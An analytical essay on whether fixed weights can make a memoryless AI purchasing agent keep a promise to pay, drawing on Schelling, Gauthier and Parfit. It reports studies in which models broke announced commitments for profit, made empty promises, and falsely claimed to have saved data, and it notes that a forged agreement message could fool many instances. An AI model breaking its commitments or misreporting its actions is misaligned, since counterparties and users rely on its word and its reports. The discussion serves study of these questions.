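# Fixed model weights as a commitment device for AI agents without memory

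## How a model without memory could be bound by a promise

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from an agreement, but one has to act first and the other would then do better by going back on it. The first party can foresee this and refuses, so both lose the gain. Most remedies, such as written contracts and reputation, work because the promiser remembers the promise, and so do others who can press for it. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots and AI agents, in its basic form has no access in one conversation to what happened in another. But every conversation uses the same weights, the fixed set of numbers that training produced. The question is whether these shared weights can make a promise from one conversation binding on the model in a later one.

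### A purchase in two conversations

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy supplies. In conversation A, the agent orders goods and promises to pay 6 once they arrive. The goods are worth 10 to the firm, and providing them costs the seller 3. The goods arrive some days later. In conversation B, which runs on the same model but has no access to conversation A, the agent decides whether to pay.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
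|---|---|---|
| The seller does not deliver | 0 | 0 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer pays | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| The seller delivers and the buyer does not pay | 10 | −3 |

When conversation B begins, the seller has already delivered, so paying the 6 gains the buyer nothing more. An agent that considers only the buyer's gain from that point on keeps the money, and the buyer ends with 10 instead of 4. But a seller who expects this will not deliver, and the buyer then gets 0. Being free to withhold payment therefore leaves the buyer 4 worse off than if it were bound to pay.

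The seller does not need certainty. If *p* is the chance of payment, delivering brings the seller 6*p* − 3 on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 3/6. The seller should therefore deliver only if it puts the chance of payment above one half. In general the threshold is the seller's cost divided by the price, so thin margins call for more trust: had the goods cost the seller 5, the chance of payment would have to exceed 5/6. (This assumes a seller who cares about the average result and has no better use for the goods.)

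In *Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) describes a similar game. Whichever player moves first, the other has an incentive to cheat, so the two can reach the outcome they both prefer only if one can commit not to cheat and the other then moves first. One of his remedies is to divide the bargain into smaller exchanges. If the seller made three deliveries, each costing 1 and priced at 2, only 1 would be at risk at a time, and a buyer who withheld a payment would lose the remaining deliveries. But the buyer could withhold the last payment without losing any later delivery, and many purchases cannot be divided, so the example uses a single delivery.

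### What stays the same between the conversations

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, gradually adjusting the weights to bring its responses closer to what the developer wants. Using the model after training is called inference, and this ordinarily reads the weights without changing them.

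An instance is one run of the model on one conversation or task. It has only the weights and its context, which is everything in its input: instructions, the messages so far, documents and tool results. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the programmer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Even within one conversation, continuity therefore comes from rereading. Anthropic is also testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. The guide adds that earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude, since a programmer may write them. A line in conversation B's input that reads "I agreed to pay 6" is therefore weak evidence that any instance agreed to anything.

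Conversation A's promise was text in conversation A's context. No one trained the model on it, so it did not change the weights, and conversation B starts from its own input. The model's policy is the rule that maps every possible input to an action, or to probabilities of actions. If the weights and the software's settings are fixed, the policy is fixed too, and an input *x* gives a definite chance of payment, π(pay | *x*). If conversation B would receive the same *x* whether conversation A had promised to pay or had walked away without a deal, the chance of payment is the same in both cases. The promise can therefore affect conversation B only by changing its input. This is an inference from how the software works, not an experimental finding, but it seems hard to avoid.

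Many products of 2026 reduce the problem with stored notes. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a paper on working memory in language agents, reproduces a typical prompt, which gives the model a list of notes from its past interactions, most relevant first, with instructions to stay consistent with them and never edit them. These notes are text stored outside the weights, and separate software selects them and pastes them into the input. A buyer with dependable notes is in roughly the position of a human purchasing department, where one clerk places the order and another reads the file and pays. This section concerns the harder case of an instance that has its weights and its own input but no stored notes.

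### What usually holds people to their promises

Schelling describes binding oneself as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so his refusal is no longer a bluff. The bet works only if the seller can see it.

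A commitment device, in the broad sense that fits AI agents, is anything that makes a later departure from a plan impossible, disadvantageous or unlikely, so that others can rely on the plan. The weights look like a candidate because an instance cannot rewrite them during a conversation. Schelling mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the lock, which leaves a robber no reason to threaten the driver. Unlike the lock, which removes an option, the weights leave an instance able to produce either "pay" or "do not pay" and only make one of them more likely. The instance also did not choose to be bound, since the developer shaped the weights and the firm chose the model. A closer parallel is another of Schelling's cases, the negotiator whose employer sends him out with instructions he cannot change.

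People mostly keep promises without bets or locks. They remember what they promised, they feel guilty if they break it, their reputation suffers, and as a last resort a court can make them pay. Conversation B has no memory of the promise, but it is less clear whether the other three apply.

Schelling counts the "right" to be sued among the useful privileges of a corporation, because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise that others will accept. An instance of a model owns nothing that a court could seize, but the firm behind it usually does, and in an ordinary purchase an unpaid seller would sue the firm. The commitment problem returns when suing is impossible or not worthwhile, such as when the seller cannot find out who runs the agent or is owed less than a lawyer's fee.

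Reputation can enforce a promise only if others learn whether it was kept and the promiser stands to lose something in later dealings. Conversation B ends when its task ends, so what sellers think of the model afterward will not affect it. The reputations of the model and the firm outlast the conversation, and either could be damaged. But this gives the instance in conversation B a reason to pay only if it already acts to protect a reputation that will not benefit it, and that tendency would have to come from its instructions or its weights.

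The remaining possibility is conscience, which, leaving aside any claim about feelings, here means a stable disposition to keep one's word even when breaking it would be advantageous. Training can put this disposition into the model's weights, so separate conversations can share it without any memory passing between them. At least one developer is aiming for something similar. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training to describe the character it wants, notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances at once. Anthropic hopes that Claude's core identity will nevertheless stay the same across interactions, and it wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, though without representing that side's interests. Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour may not match these intentions, so a seller could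 not treat the document as proof that Claude will pay an invoice.

### The general rule and the particular debt

Suppose training has worked and the weights contain a rule such as "pay what was validly agreed". This rule is a standing commitment that existed before the deal for the seller's goods and applies to any number of deals. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a disposition to keep fair agreements with others who keep theirs can serve an agent's own interests, an idea he called constrained maximization.

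The agent made its particular promise, "Pay this seller 6 for this delivery", in conversation A, after training had ended, so the weights cannot contain it. The agent is like an honest man with amnesia who is ready to pay all his debts but does not know that he has any. A cruder rule, such as "pay every invoice", would not solve this, because an agent with that rule would also pay every fraudster who sent one.

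How tightly the promise binds the buyer therefore depends on what "validly" means, and the two sides will want different definitions. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry out a threat, because the other side will expect any loophole to be used. A seller would want the payment rule to be just as strict, since a buyer that withholds payment whenever its judgment favours doing so has not committed itself to much. The buyer has reasons to want some discretion, because goods can arrive broken and orders can turn out to be forged. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules. It concedes that this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable, and it sees a case for firm commitments where their absence would invite manipulation.

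### How the promise can fail

The promise can fail if the instance in conversation B is unwilling to keep it, if that instance hasn't been told that it owes anything, or if someone has altered the weights in the meantime.

There is some evidence that models can be unwilling to keep a promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six classic games, each played only once. The model read the rules, its own publicly announced move and the other players' announced moves, then chose its real move in private. With three to five players, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In the games with only two options, they took individually profitable deviations more than 70% of the time. Lack of information cannot explain this, because the announcement was in the input. For most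 of the models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise, which looks more like calculating payoffs without considering the promise than like scheming.

Those figures may not apply directly to the purchase, because the researchers assigned the announcements, so no model was breaking its own word. Shi and colleagues expect that models that depart from assigned commitments would also depart from their own, but they leave that test to later work. Their count also includes deviations that left the group no worse off, which few people would call betrayal, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that a model will keep to an announced plan merely because the announcement is in its context.

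An instance may be willing to keep a promise but not know that one was made. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related failure, in which an agent promises later action that nothing in its set-up can carry out, such as "I'll remember next time" from a system with no memory. The paper starts from the philosopher John Searle's condition that a promise presupposes a speaker who is able to perform the act. Whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's configuration when it makes the promise, so an observer can check this immediately, without waiting to see whether the agent breaks it.

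Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 293 requests for some later action. When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, they failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have done something they had not done. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate in that condition. The automatic checker flagged too many responses, but the overall rate was still at least 31.5% after the harshest correction against human labels. Telling the models plainly that they run only when the user writes and keep no memory lowered the overall rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, mostly because it declined and told users how to get the result themselves, although it was also the judge of its own replies.

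Even with a memory tool, the small models still failed in 28.8% of responses, and in about a tenth of all responses they reported having saved a preference without making the call that would save it. The purchasing agent in conversation A could easily do the same. Its promise that "We will pay on delivery" is empty unless the terms somehow reach conversation B's input.

Altered weights can undo the commitment even when both conversations go as intended. Between the order and the delivery, the developer or the firm may fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training, or replace it with another. Conversation B then runs on a policy that the seller never dealt with. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can pay the third party to call it off. Whoever controls the weights can similarly release the model from its promise. In the purchase,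 this may be the buyer, who gains 6 by doing so.

Even a promise that the model would keep despite all this can be useless if the seller does not believe it. Suppose the model would pay nine times in ten, but the seller puts the chance at four in ten. The seller expects to lose 0.6 on average and does not deliver, although delivering would have earned it 2.4 on average. If the two probabilities are reversed, the seller delivers and loses 0.6 on average. Assurances from conversation A do little to correct either mistake, because a model that never pays can write "I always pay" as easily as a reliable one. As Schelling remarked about persuasion, it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a buyer that wants to be believed does best to start by making its claim true. The seller still needs evidence that an unreliable model could not have supplied as easily.

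## When it pays to be disposed to keep agreements

A buyer that pays gives up the 6 it could have kept by fooling the seller. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest alone, argues that the disposition to pay can still be worth having.

Gauthier's opponent is the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him more. Esmaeili (2021) sets out the dispute from Gauthier's text in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. The Foole will make agreements as long as he believes the others will think it rational to keep them. Gauthier replies that someone who agrees on these terms has not really agreed to cooperate. Hobbes relied on a government to force people to comply, whereas Gauthier wanted compliance to rest on individual rationality alone. According to *Morals by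 Convention*, a doctoral thesis on Gauthier's project, Hobbes's account is more plausible because it includes an enforcer. The purchase is a hard case when the seller cannot sue because it then has no enforcer.

### Two types of agent

A straightforward maximizer does whatever best serves its interests, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer is willing to do its part in a joint strategy, a plan with a role for each party, such as "the seller delivers, then the buyer pays". It does so only if the plan would give a nearly fair and efficient result if everyone followed it, and only if it actually expects to do better this way than if nobody cooperated. If it believes the other party is a straightforward maximizer, it acts like one too.

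The fairness condition matters because an agent that accepts any deal better than no deal will be offered very little. Gauthier calls such an agent broadly compliant, and he reserves the term constrained maximizer for agents that hold out for nearly fair terms. He considers terms fair when they make the largest relative concession by any party as small as possible. The purchase creates a gain of 10 − 3 = 7, and either side could at most hope for all of it. Equal concessions would give each side 3.5, at a price of 6.5. The agreed price of 6 gives the buyer 4 and the seller 3, which is close to the equal split.

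A disposition to keep agreements makes a difference only when a party can gain by breaking one. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that in repeated dealings a far-sighted straightforward maximizer, like a constrained one, can be expected to cooperate for as long as the other side does. They differ in the last round, when defecting no longer puts future cooperation at risk and only the constrained maximizer still cooperates. The last payment in Schelling's instalments is exposed for the same reason. McClennen also describes a game in which both players can keep revising their announced choices until neither wants to change, after which a referee carries the choices out. Neither player can defect alone in that game, so straightforward maximizers cooperate too.

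Gauthier's main example of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some critics say that cooperating in this game contradicts the logic of game theory. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that this depends on what the payoffs mean. He takes them to show how a player would rank the outcomes if the choice were that player's alone. On this reading, the payoffs do not determine how the player will act when another person is also choosing, so their definition does not settle whether cooperation is rational.

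### If everyone could see everyone's disposition

Gauthier's argument is easiest to follow with four payoffs, scaled from 0 to 1. The numbers in the last column are only for illustration.

| What happens to the agent | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | u'' | 2/3 |
| Neither cooperates | u' | 1/3 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

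Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. The Foole would reason that he has a chance *r* of meeting someone who cooperates, whatever his own disposition. He would therefore expect *r* + (1 − *r*)u' as a straightforward maximizer but only *r*u'' + (1 − *r*)u' as a constrained one. With the example payoffs and *r* = 1/2, these are 2/3 and 1/2, so he would conclude that he should remain a straightforward maximizer.

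Gauthier's objection is that constrained maximizers do not cooperate with just anyone. Suppose that people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximizer then never meets a willing partner and always gets u', which is 1/3 in the example. A constrained maximizer still cooperates with others of its kind and expects 1/2. McClennen explains that this agent benefits through its opportunities to choose, and not through the choices it makes. Once the other party has cooperated, defecting would still bring more, but a straightforward maximizer would not have been given the chance. (Whether it is rational to act on the disposition at that point is a further question.)

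### Translucency

Neither people nor language models are transparent. Gauthier more realistically assumes translucency, which means that others can detect an agent's disposition with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer will deceive a constrained one when they meet.

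Both types start from u', the payoff without cooperation. A constrained maximizer gains u'' − u' when it cooperates with another of its kind, which happens with probability *rp*. It loses u' when a straightforward maximizer takes it in, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' when it takes in a constrained one, which happens with probability *rq*. The expected payoffs are therefore:

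Constrained: u' + *rp*(u'' − u') − (1 − *r*)*q*u'

Straightforward: u' + *rq*(1 − u')

The constrained disposition pays if its expected payoff is larger. Removing u' from both sides and dividing by *rq*(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition, as Esmaeili reports it:

*p*/*q* > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − *r*)u' / [*r*(u'' − u')]

The left side compares successful cooperation with successful deception. On the right, (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is the gain from exploiting a partner divided by the gain from cooperating. This ratio is always greater than 1 because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. The rest of the right side is the loss from being exploited, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

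With the example payoffs, the right side is 1 + 1/*r*. To see how demanding this condition is, suppose every agent reads any partner correctly with the same probability *d*. Two agents recognize each other only if both read correctly, so *p* = *d*². A single misreading is enough for an agent to be deceived, so *q* = 1 − *d*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy needed (*d*) |
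|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | about 92% |
| 0.5 | 3 | about 79% |
| 0.9 | about 2.1 | about 74% |

Agents that guessed would have *p* = 1/4 and *q* = 1/2, so *p* would be only half of *q*, which is far too low in every row. Even if almost everyone were a constrained maximizer, *p* would have to be more than twice *q*. Having more constrained maximizers in the population therefore helps, but agents still need to be able to tell the types apart. Gauthier accepts this and concludes that people who want to benefit from cooperation have to cultivate that ability.

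### How well the seller must read the buyer

In the purchase, the seller moves first and only the buyer can cheat. Suppose that the seller correctly identifies the buyer's policy with probability *a*, whether the policy is to pay or to withhold, and delivers only to a buyer it takes for a payer. A buyer with a paying policy gets the goods with probability *a* and gains 4 each time, so it expects 4*a*. A buyer with a withholding policy gets them only when the seller is mistaken, and then gains 10, so it expects 10(1 − *a*). Paying is the better policy if

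4*a* > 10(1 − *a*), which means *a* > 5/7, or about 71%.

If the seller is right 60% of the time, the paying policy earns 2.4 on average and the withholding policy earns 4. At 80%, they earn 3.2 and 2. The accuracy needed for paying to earn more also depends on the price. It is about 59% at a price of 3, which just covers the seller's cost, and about 91% at a price of 9, because a buyer that keeps little of the gain from trade loses little by being shut out.

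The seller's two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. If it trusts a paying buyer with probability *t* and a withholding buyer with probability *f*, paying wins when 4*t* > 10*f*, or when *t*/*f* exceeds 2.5. Gauthier's condition gives the same number when u' is 0 and u'' is 4/10, which are the buyer's payoffs here on his scale. The part of the formula for being exploited drops out, because a buyer that pays after delivery cannot be cheated by a seller who has already delivered. (It could still receive bad goods, but the example leaves that out.)

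This calculation includes only the buyer's money. A firm that also cares about honesty, or fears a lawsuit, would accept a policy of paying even at a lower accuracy.

### Objections to the argument

Critics have questioned both the calculation and the idea that an agent can choose its disposition. In an earlier essay, Gauthier argued that a constrained maximizer must expect more than a straightforward maximizer because it has some chance of entering agreements and the straightforward one has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, replies that the gains from cooperation must also outweigh the losses from occasionally being exploited. The *p*/*q* condition in the later book accounts for these losses, but Heath's other objection still applies. Each player must be able to detect dispositions, and how well each can do this must be common knowledge, meaning that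 everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If a seller is right about buyers 80% of the time but believes it is guessing, it will not act on its readings, so a buyer disposed to pay gains nothing from them.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a case that Gauthier's calculation ignored, in which a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and defects while the other cooperates. Whether these accidents make the disposition more or less attractive depends on the payoffs. In the example, one party gets 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 (u') that each gets when neither cooperates. As an illustration (the figures are not Franssen's), when half the population is constrained, counting these accidents lowers the required accuracy from 79% to 75%. If u' were above 1/2, they would make the disposition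 less attractive.

Franssen's main and more serious criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single rational actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. When two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

The 5/7 calculation assumes that the seller follows a rule of delivering whenever the buyer looks like a payer. A seller maximizing its own gain would also consider how many buyers are payers. Suppose its readings of buyers are 80% accurate. As before, it should deliver only if the chance of payment is above one half. If fewer than 20% of buyers are payers, even a buyer who looks like one will probably not pay, so the seller delivers to no one. If more than 80% are payers, even a buyer who looks like a cheat will probably pay, so the seller delivers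 to everyone. When the seller delivers to everyone, a withholding buyer earns 10 and a paying buyer earns 4, even though the seller's accuracy is above 5/7.

So if buyers switch to whichever policy earns more, the share who pay cannot settle above 80%. When enough buyers are honest, the seller has no reason to check, and without checks honest buyers no longer earn more than dishonest ones. This does not refute Gauthier's argument for every market. A seller that screens buyers automatically and never delivers to those who fail is close to the rule-follower that Franssen describes, and the 5/7 threshold holds against such a seller. But the seller would have to keep to its screening rule even when ignoring it would bring more sales, which is itself a commitment problem.

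Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, finds flaws even in the argument about transparent agents. In one of his examples, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward maximizer who will certainly defect. Row and Column know this but cooperate anyway, because they get 3 each by cooperating and would get 2 each if everyone defected. Level therefore benefits from their cooperation without contributing. This is a counterexample to Gauthier's claim that cooperation brings no benefits unless it excludes straightforward maximizers. It matters less for the purchase, where the seller deals with one buyer and can simply refuse. It would matter more if several buyers shared the cost of something they could all use.

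The same example shows how easily a constrained maximizer can stop cooperating. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating and would defect as well, even though its own disposition had not changed.

Expectations can also prevent cooperation between two constrained maximizers who have correctly identified each other. With the example payoffs, an agent that believes its partner will cooperate with probability *x* expects 2/3 × *x* from cooperating. It is disposed to cooperate only if this is more than 1/3, so *x* must be above one half. If each puts the other's chance of cooperating at 0.4, both will defect, and each will have been right that the other would probably defect. Each is willing to cooperate if the other does, but that willingness alone doesn't determine what either will do.

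Sugden's example of two footballers suggests a reply. They must both go left or both go right, without time to talk. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both go right, 11%. If they choose differently, they have no chance. Even though going right together is better, a player who asks only "What should I do, given what I expect of my teammate?" has no decisive reason to go right until he knows what his teammate will do. The players can solve the problem through team reasoning, which means asking "What should we do?" instead. Sugden sees constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning and thinks that Gauthier should have applied the idea to coordination problems too. Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other are in much the same position as the footballers, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but cooperation is better for both.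 If they reason as a team, they cooperate. Gauthier's definition does not require team reasoning, so anyone who wanted an agent to have the disposition would have to build it in as well.

Heath also raises the more basic objection that Gauthier says rational agents would choose to become constrained maximizers but does not explain how they could. Someone who has always acted on self-interest cannot acquire a new disposition just by seeing that it would benefit him. He may sincerely resolve to keep his agreements and then break the first one that becomes inconvenient.

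Heath's alternative explains cooperation without a special disposition. In his model, agents interact repeatedly and receive signals about how others have acted, and they cooperate because a breach would end cooperation in later rounds. Maintaining this threat requires no sacrifice, since rational agents never give anyone cause to carry it out. This is a good account of why many people keep their agreements, but it applies only to a party that cares about the later rounds. The instance in conversation B has no later rounds of its own, so it would need the kind of disposition that Heath's model was meant to avoid.

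### When a developer chooses the disposition

These works do not discuss language models, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. Of the objections, a trained model best answers the one that an agent has no mechanism for acquiring the disposition to keep agreements. A developer can train a model to keep fair agreements, so the model does not have to reason its way into a new character. Training may not succeed, however. The models that Shi and colleagues tested often departed from announced moves when this was profitable, so a developer that wanted a constrained maximizer would have to check that training had produced one.

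Gauthier's agent chooses its disposition by weighing its own gains and losses, but a developer chooses a purchasing agent's disposition through training. The firm then pays the 6, and the instance neither gains nor loses any money. The 5/7 threshold therefore indicates which model a self-interested firm would want for its purchases, but the developer may have different reasons. It might train its model to pay even if some customers would prefer an agent that cheats, because dishonest agents would damage its business with everyone else. It might also let customers override the disposition, in which case a seller would have to judge the firm as well as the model.

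Gauthier treats the dispositions of others as fixed while an agent chooses its own. Sobel asks what happens if they are not independent of that choice. This may seem a remote possibility for people, but it is the normal case when a model deals with copies of itself. The copies share the same weights, so a developer that changes one copy's disposition changes them all.

Suppose half of a model's encounters are with copies of itself, and one in five of its other partners is a constrained maximizer. If the developer trains the model to be a straightforward maximizer, 10% of the partners it meets will be constrained. If the developer trains it to be constrained, the share rises to 60%. With the example payoffs, and with *p* and *q* the same for copies and strangers, the constrained disposition then does better whenever *p* is greater than *q*. For a lone agent entering the outside population,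 where *r* is 0.2, *p* would have to be more than six times *q* for the constrained disposition to do better. If the model met only its own copies, any chance of mutual recognition would be enough.

This advantage depends on copies meeting and behaving alike. The buyer in the original example gains nothing from it if the seller is a person or a different model. Two copies may also have different instructions, and one told to maximize its client's profit above all else may not act like a constrained maximizer. Even when the weights are identical, each copy needs some evidence about the other agent before it can safely cooperate.

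Sharing weights can also make exploitation worse. Gauthier's *q* is an average over many encounters between different people, and a cheat who fools one of them may fail with the next. If a cheat finds a message that one instance of a model accepts as proof of a valid agreement, the cheat can send it to thousands of other instances, and most will probably accept it too.

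## Whether keeping the promise is rational when the time comes

Suppose the instance in conversation B (instance B) has a genuine record of the deal. The goods have arrived, the price is 6, and the seller cannot sue. The buyer ends up with 4 if instance B pays and with 10 if it does not. Gauthier's condition on *p*/*q* specifies when a buyer benefits from being disposed to pay. It does not settle whether paying is rational now that the disposition has brought in the goods and can only cost the buyer 6.

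A trained model may pay whether or not payment is rational, because its weights determine what it does. But capable models reason before they act. If good reasoning favours keeping the money, a model that reasons better could be less likely to pay, and a developer that wants it to pay would have to train it to resist a sound argument.

### Rational to have but irrational to act on

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a disposition can be rational to have and still irrational to act on. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) defends the point with an example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, the man beats his children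 because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber saw him take the drug and knows how it works, these acts protect nobody. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that they are rational just because they are side effects of a useful state.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier applies the test of maximizing utility to dispositions and judges particular choices by the disposition they come from. If the disposition to pay is the best one to have, paying is rational, even though withholding would bring in more. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) objects that Gauthier asserts without argument that a rational disposition makes the acts that come from it rational.

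Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (*Analysis*, 1983) shows the same gap without any insanity. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010) reproduces a version in which a billionaire offers a person a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money will arrive hours before the time to drink, and the person can keep it without drinking, so by then drinking would bring only pain. Someone who foresees this will expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something one expects not to do.

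In the purchase, receiving the goods corresponds to receiving the million dollars, and paying corresponds to drinking the toxin. Training can give a model the intention in advance, which is one advantage over Kavka's person, who must form it by midnight just by deciding to. The model would then win the prize, but that would not show that drinking is rational.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that keeping the promise is rational. His example, adapted from Hume, closely resembles the purchase. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has received help he gains nothing by returning it. He is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will get him the help. But he cannot sincerely promise something he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. He might give a sincere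 assurance and later break it, but he cannot plan to do both. The best plan he can choose is to promise help and then give it.

Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including both the choices it makes possible and the ones it recommends. An agent who deliberates in a way that honours assurances can give them sincerely, so this way of deliberating is rational, and so are the acts it supports. He adds that a person might reasonably spend an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into his mouth, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink the toxin would achieve the same result with less misery.

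The farmer has to predict his own conduct, but the instance in conversation A has to predict what another instance will do. It can still give a sincere assurance if it has good grounds to believe that the model keeps its promises. Without such grounds, its promise is at best a hopeful prediction.

The 1994 article also limits the commitment by holding that honouring an assurance is rational only if the agent expects to end up better off than if it had made no commitment. In the purchase, paying leaves the buyer with 4, and no deal would have left it with 0, so instance B should pay. But if the firm's plans have changed and the goods are now worth only 5 to it, paying 6 would leave the buyer with −1, so on this test it no longer has a reason to pay. Most people would say that the buyer had made a bad bargain and still owed the money. Gauthier discusses a similar puzzle about unexpected costs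 but leaves it for another occasion. A seller dealing with an agent that reasoned this way would have to consider how likely the goods are to lose their value to the buyer.

### Whether the disposition can justify the act

Parfit's main objection to inheritance is that a disposition can be useful at one time and disastrous at another. He imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the second person should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

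Gauthier once accepted this. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit replies that this isn't enough, because ignoring threats may have saved the man's life earlier, which would make the disposition worthwhile overall. The obvious fix is to require that the disposition be beneficial now. It would then be rational for the man to hand over the coconut, but also for instance B to keep the money, since a disposition to pay has no further use once the seller has delivered.

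Parfit allows one exception, for someone who is negotiating a new agreement when the time comes to keep an old one. People are only occasionally in this position, but a widely used model normally would be, because other instances with the same weights are negotiating at almost any moment. The disposition would still be helping those instances gain trust while instance B decides whether to pay. This inference supports paying only if the other deals matter to instance B. If they all belong to other firms, and instance B cares only about its own client's money, the disposition again only costs that client money.

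Shelly Kagan suggested a different objection, which Parfit adopts. Gauthier's original argument starts from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it best serves the agent's interests. Since believing Gauthier's theory would serve those interests, the standard theory recommends believing it. But the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation gives no reason to believe Gauthier's. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the two theories give the same advice when the agent's surroundings are fixed and nobody is responding to its choice, and that an agent can choose its policy in such a setting. The standard theory might therefore be right about that choice even if Gauthier's is right about dealings with others.

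MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that Gauthier would not get the result he wants even if acts inherited rationality from profitable dispositions. Before the seller delivers, the buyer's most profitable disposition is to pay. After delivery, it is to withhold payment, so instance B should adopt that disposition and act on it. Making the first disposition irrevocable would secure the payment, but in MacIntosh's view it would only prevent the agent from doing what has become rational.

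Dean answers that if a policy is the best one for a situation, it is perverse to say that it becomes wrong merely because that situation arises, since the buyer foresaw everything that has happened. MacIntosh agrees that the buyer foresaw it, but thinks the important change is that the disposition can no longer influence the seller. So they disagree about when to evaluate the policy. A developer has to evaluate it in advance, because one set of weights will handle many debts. This is a good reason to train a model that pays, but it does not oblige instance B, which faces one debt after delivery, to evaluate the policy from the developer's position.

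Fixed weights complicate Parfit's side of the argument. The drugged man's state would have protected his children even if he had sat quietly all evening, so he could have had its benefit without the acts it produced. But a model's disposition to pay on the input that instance B receives is just a high chance of paying on that input, so the model cannot benefit from the disposition without being likely to pay. This makes the payment more predictable, but Parfit would deny that it makes paying rational. In his view, an agent could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but its own desires or dispositions prevented it. An act can therefore be irrational even when the agent's character made every other act causally impossible.

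### A mechanism or a changed preference

MacIntosh's earlier article poses a dilemma for Gauthier about what the disposition is. It could be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. The agent may have had an excellent reason to acquire the mechanism, but the mechanism only causes cooperation and does not make it rational. Or the disposition could be a change in preferences, so that the agent now values cooperating with other cooperators for its own sake. Cooperation is then rational and voluntary, but it is no longer constrained, because the agent is doing what it most prefers.

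MacIntosh favours changed preferences. An agent that foresees the prisoner's dilemma can serve its existing preferences by acquiring a new one, and it is then also maximizing when it acts on the new one. If paying the debt is worth *k* to instance B, in the same units as the buyer's money, B will pay when 4 + *k* is greater than 10, so the preference must be worth more than 6. An agent whose preference is worth 8 would pay this debt but default on a debt of 9. A mechanism need not have such a limit, although it might also pay a debt that the buyer had good reason to dispute.

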